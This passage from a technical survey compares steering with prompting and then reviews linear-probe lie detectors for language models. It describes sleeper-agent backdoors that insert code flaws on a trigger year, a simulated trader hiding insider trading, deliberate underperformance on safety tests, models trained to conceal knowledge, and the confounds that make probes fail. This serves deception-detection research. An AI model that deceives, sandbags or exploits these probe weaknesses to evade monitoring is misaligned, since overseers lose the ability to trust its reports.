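Prompting was best at introducing a topic on all three models, while contrastive covariance steering was best on the other three tests. The plain difference in means also beat prompting on those tests with Gemma. On the other two models, it matched or trailed prompting on personality and emotion.

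The comparison somewhat favored steering. Xenos and colleagues picked the steering strength with the best score for each concept, but prompted the model with a short instruction in fixed wording. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept, and chose the steering strength using different instructions from those used for the final score. Xenos and colleagues also had 23 people rate 296 answers. The human and automatic ratings put the steering methods in the same order, but the human study did not include prompting.

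Steering may have an advantage over prompting in long conversations, where a model can gradually stop following an instruction given at the start. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B on five AxBench concepts and measured the share of replies that were fluent and on the concept. Between the first few turns and the last few, the share fell from 91 to 71 percent with a system prompt and from 93 to 80 percent with contrastive covariance steering. With plain difference-in-means steering, it fell from 36 to 10 percent as the model began to repeat itself.

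All three models are small by the standards of late 2026. In AxBench, prompting beat the difference in means by more on the larger Gemma than on the smaller one, so the gap may be wider still on the strongest models. Few outside researchers can test this, because companies usually offer their best models only through a text interface.

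## Detecting lies with honest and dishonest instructions

Steering changes what a model writes, but a developer may want only a warning when the model lies. The usual contrast pair for this purpose states the same fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Researchers fit a probe to the model's activations at the fact, where both texts have the same words. They then apply the probe to replies the model writes in other situations, hoping that high scores indicate lies.

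### Instruction, falsity and intent

Such a probe could detect that the prompt tells the model to deceive, that the text is false, or that the model intends to mislead someone. These often occur together, but not always.

| Situation | Instruction to deceive | False text | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an instruction to lie, researchers insert a true statement as the model's reply | Yes | No | Unclear |
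| The model gets a date wrong | No | Yes | No |
| The model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat | No | Yes | Probably not |
| The model mentions only a product's good points to hide a defect | No | No | Yes |

Intent matters most for the most serious risks, such as a model that hides its aims from its developers, but it is also the hardest thing to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare some apparent examples to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may just have learned that whining opens the door. Likewise, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice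 may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

Role-play is another difficulty. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, an honesty test, in which a secret service agent has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini gave the false answer along with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini usually maintained this when questioned, so it may have been mistaken rather than lying. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

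Researchers could instead look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. A detector of falsehoods would also miss deception that uses only true statements.

### The same fact under two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, adapted the instruction pairs of representation engineering. One instruction is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other has "a dishonest" in place of "an honest". The method has four steps:

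1. Insert the same simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply to each instruction.
2. Record the activation at every token of the statement except the last five.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came before the statement.
4. Score a new reply by averaging the probe's outputs over its tokens.

Leaving out the last five tokens is meant to keep the probe from using the truth of the statement, because the probe reads "The blue whale is the" but not the word that follows. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such a probe has to learn the model's intent. But the pairs don't separate intent from instruction, because every text on the dishonest side follows an instruction to be dishonest. The model also didn't choose the words of the statement, so it is doubtful that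 it intended to mislead anyone with them.

The probe nevertheless worked on very different material, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included a simulated trader who conceals insider trading from a manager and a model that deliberately underperforms on safety tests. The trading scenario gives the model a reason to lie but no instruction to, so the probe's success there suggests that it had learned more than the wording of its training prompts.

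A working detector also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs to wrongly flag about 1 percent of ordinary replies, and reported that the probe caught 96 percent of the lies in a role-play test. Cooney repeated the test and found that the published code had calculated the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the lies. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

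### One question about the model itself

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had used an even smaller contrast in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that developers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In the main experiment, the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The probe had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would misbehave.

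The training data was one pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The researchers subtracted the middle-layer activation for "yes" from the one for "no", and measured how far the activation at the last token of each new prompt lay along the resulting direction. They compared directions from several sources.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
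| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The word "no" can't explain the result, even though a single pair completely confounds it with the answer's meaning. "Are you doing something dangerous?" worked about as well, with "yes" as the answer that stood for danger. The success of some random directions suggests a better explanation, which is that prompts that would trigger the flaws differed so prominently from those that would not that many directions could pick up the difference. In some middle layers, the top principal component of the activations for coding questions separated the two kinds of prompts.

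Anthropic cautioned that this prominence might come from the training that created the sleeper agents, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive another way. The probe predicted bad behaviour even though the prompt contained no instruction to deceive and no false statement, but this does not show that the model intended to deceive. Smith and colleagues question whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or only responds to its trigger.

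### The choice of instruction

Natarajan and colleagues studied how much the choice of instruction pair matters. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion and concealment. They also used it to write control pairs about harmless behaviour, such as joking, and 34 variations in phrasing. In the pair for overt lies, one instruction tells the model to state the truth exactly as given and the other tells it to state the opposite.

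They then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The instruction pair accounted for a similar share, 71.0 percent, on Llama 3.3 70B. These shares depend partly on the range of options tested, and with only three layers to choose from, the choice of layer was unlikely to have much effect. Natarajan and colleagues take the result as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than the content of the facts. The result is equally compatible with probes that detect the instruction itself, because changing the instruction changes both the wording and any intent it produces.

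They next compared the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies.

| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest-dishonest pair | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type of deception for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

A single better pair therefore gained 0.032, while matching the pair to each dataset gained 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each match using the same results they reported. The best of the 16 types on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent by chance. They also generated test data for each type, so they could match the pair in advance. The matching pair beat the original one for 12 of the 16 types, but was among the three best for only 8.

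The largest improvement was on MASK questions in which a role puts pressure on the model to lie about a known fact. The original pair had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. In one question, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about faulty software before two crashes. The original probe marked a truthful reply as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies marked it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may mark a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

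More varied pairs do not help in general. When Cooney trained probes on the varied instruction pairs and tested them on 31 models, median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Role-play and obedience

The Boeing example suggests that the original probe does not distinguish dishonesty from disobedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) looked for this and other confounds by testing eight earlier probes on three models that played characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The prompts described the character but did not tell the model what to answer.

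The characters sincerely believe what they say, so their false answers involve no obvious intent to mislead. Von Klinski and colleagues still counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a user receives the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. Their tests therefore measure how well a probe detects false statements.

The first test compared true answers after an ordinary assistant prompt with false answers after a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test put both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests each set the truth against one possible confound:

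- Likelihood: a game rewards wrong answers, so the false answer is the one the model is more likely to give.
- Character's belief: a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves the model free to disagree.
- Obedience: the prompt asks for "7+6" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the earlier probes and a new one. DolusChat is a large collection of honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts.

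| Contrast used for training | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with reasons to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
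| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction-trained probe looked useful at first, but it did slightly worse than guessing when both answers followed the same prompt. In the obedience test, it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest than the correct one. Its training pairs may have encouraged this. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the inserted facts were true, so a model that states one after an instruction to be dishonest appears to disobey. Leaving out the last five tokens hides this apparent disobedience only if the rest of the sentence does not reveal the fact. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes had a similar problem, because their training data never separated the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give.

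Von Klinski and colleagues removed most of the problem with a better contrast. They started with true and false statements and their negations, to avoid the failures on "not" described earlier, and added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the prompt says always to answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled dishonest, so in these examples the true answer is always the one that disobeys the instruction and is unlikely. Adding the questions raised the AUROC on the shared character prompt from 0.885 to 0.976 on Llama. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the reply, instead of at the last word, had already improved results considerably.

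The new training set was designed to remove the likelihood and obedience confounds, so the new probe's perfect scores on those tests are less impressive. The character test is more independent, and the new probe also did well on it, scoring 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. On Gemma 3, however, the DolusChat probe did slightly better, at 0.934, and the new probe scored only 0.693 for the wizard. There are probably other confounds too, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

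### Types of lie and kinds of probe

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, asked whether the failures come from the type of lie in the training data or from the simplicity of linear probes. They trained probes on standard labelled examples and DolusChat replies, which contain fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the probes on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression on Mistral Small 3.1 24B, with fabrications as the added lies. The layers are 20 and 66 percent of the way through the model.

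| Lie in the test | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to avoid helping with harm | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

More complicated probes did not solve the problem. Logistic regression averaged 0.47 across tests and layers, a probe that also used products of coordinates averaged 0.42, and one based on Bürger and colleagues' two directions averaged 0.48. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B, features from a sparse autoencoder worked about as well as the ordinary activations. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves, using activations after a follow-up question about deception, averaged 0.93 on Mistral, so the model's activations did contain information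 that separated the honest replies from the dishonest ones.

The type of lie in the training data affected how well the probes worked, but no type was best throughout. At the later layer, fabrications worked best for the first test in the table and omissions for the last two. The best probe for the lies about gender used no DolusChat replies. A mixture of all three types was never best, so more variety did not fix the problem with the contrast.

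Moustafa and colleagues interpret the scores of 0.13 and 0.14 as a sign that the model represents a direct fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Obedience could also explain the scores, although they did not test this. Safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, so the denial may resemble the approved response. The DolusChat probe of von Klinski and colleagues scored 0.032 on the obedience test with Llama but 0.989 with Gemma 3.

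Some of the labels are also doubtful. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B an earlier version of the test about avoiding harm, it often chose a wrong answer and told the user it had done so deliberately, which hardly counts as deception. In the published version, Cooney's automated check disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34 percent of the Llama 3.3 70B replies labelled as lies.

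### Lies without an instruction

Lie detectors are ultimately meant for cases where nobody has told the model to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told under instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. The directions from honest to deceptive replies in the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The two kinds of deception therefore have something in common but are far from identical.

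| Training | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Uninstructed | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Uninstructed | Uninstructed | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Uninstructed | 0.893 |

The last row is the best result from several choices of token. When the probe also had to classify the type of lie, the version trained on instructed lies identified only 16 percent of the uninstructed fabrications and 39 percent of the omissions. Luikham suggests that uninstructed lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious instructed ones. For steering, however, vectors from instructed lies generally worked better.

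*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gap on two Llama models. Its detectors distinguished instructed lies from truthful replies with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but uninstructed lies with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.72. Uninstructed lies made up about 9 percent of the deceptive test replies for the smaller model and 4 percent for the larger one. If uninstructed lies were as rare in the training data, the detectors had few examples of them to learn from.

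Cooney tested a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on 13 models trained to conceal something. One had learned to treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and its written reasoning mentioned the gender even when its answer denied knowing it. This behavior is better evidence than an instruction to lie that the model believes one thing and writes another, although the training had also taught the model to mention the gender in its reasoning.

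On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on lies that the original models told in response to prompts. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited the scores. Training was not the only cause, because the probe's balanced accuracy was also about 0.5 when Cooney prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret, but its median on the trained models was 0.65.
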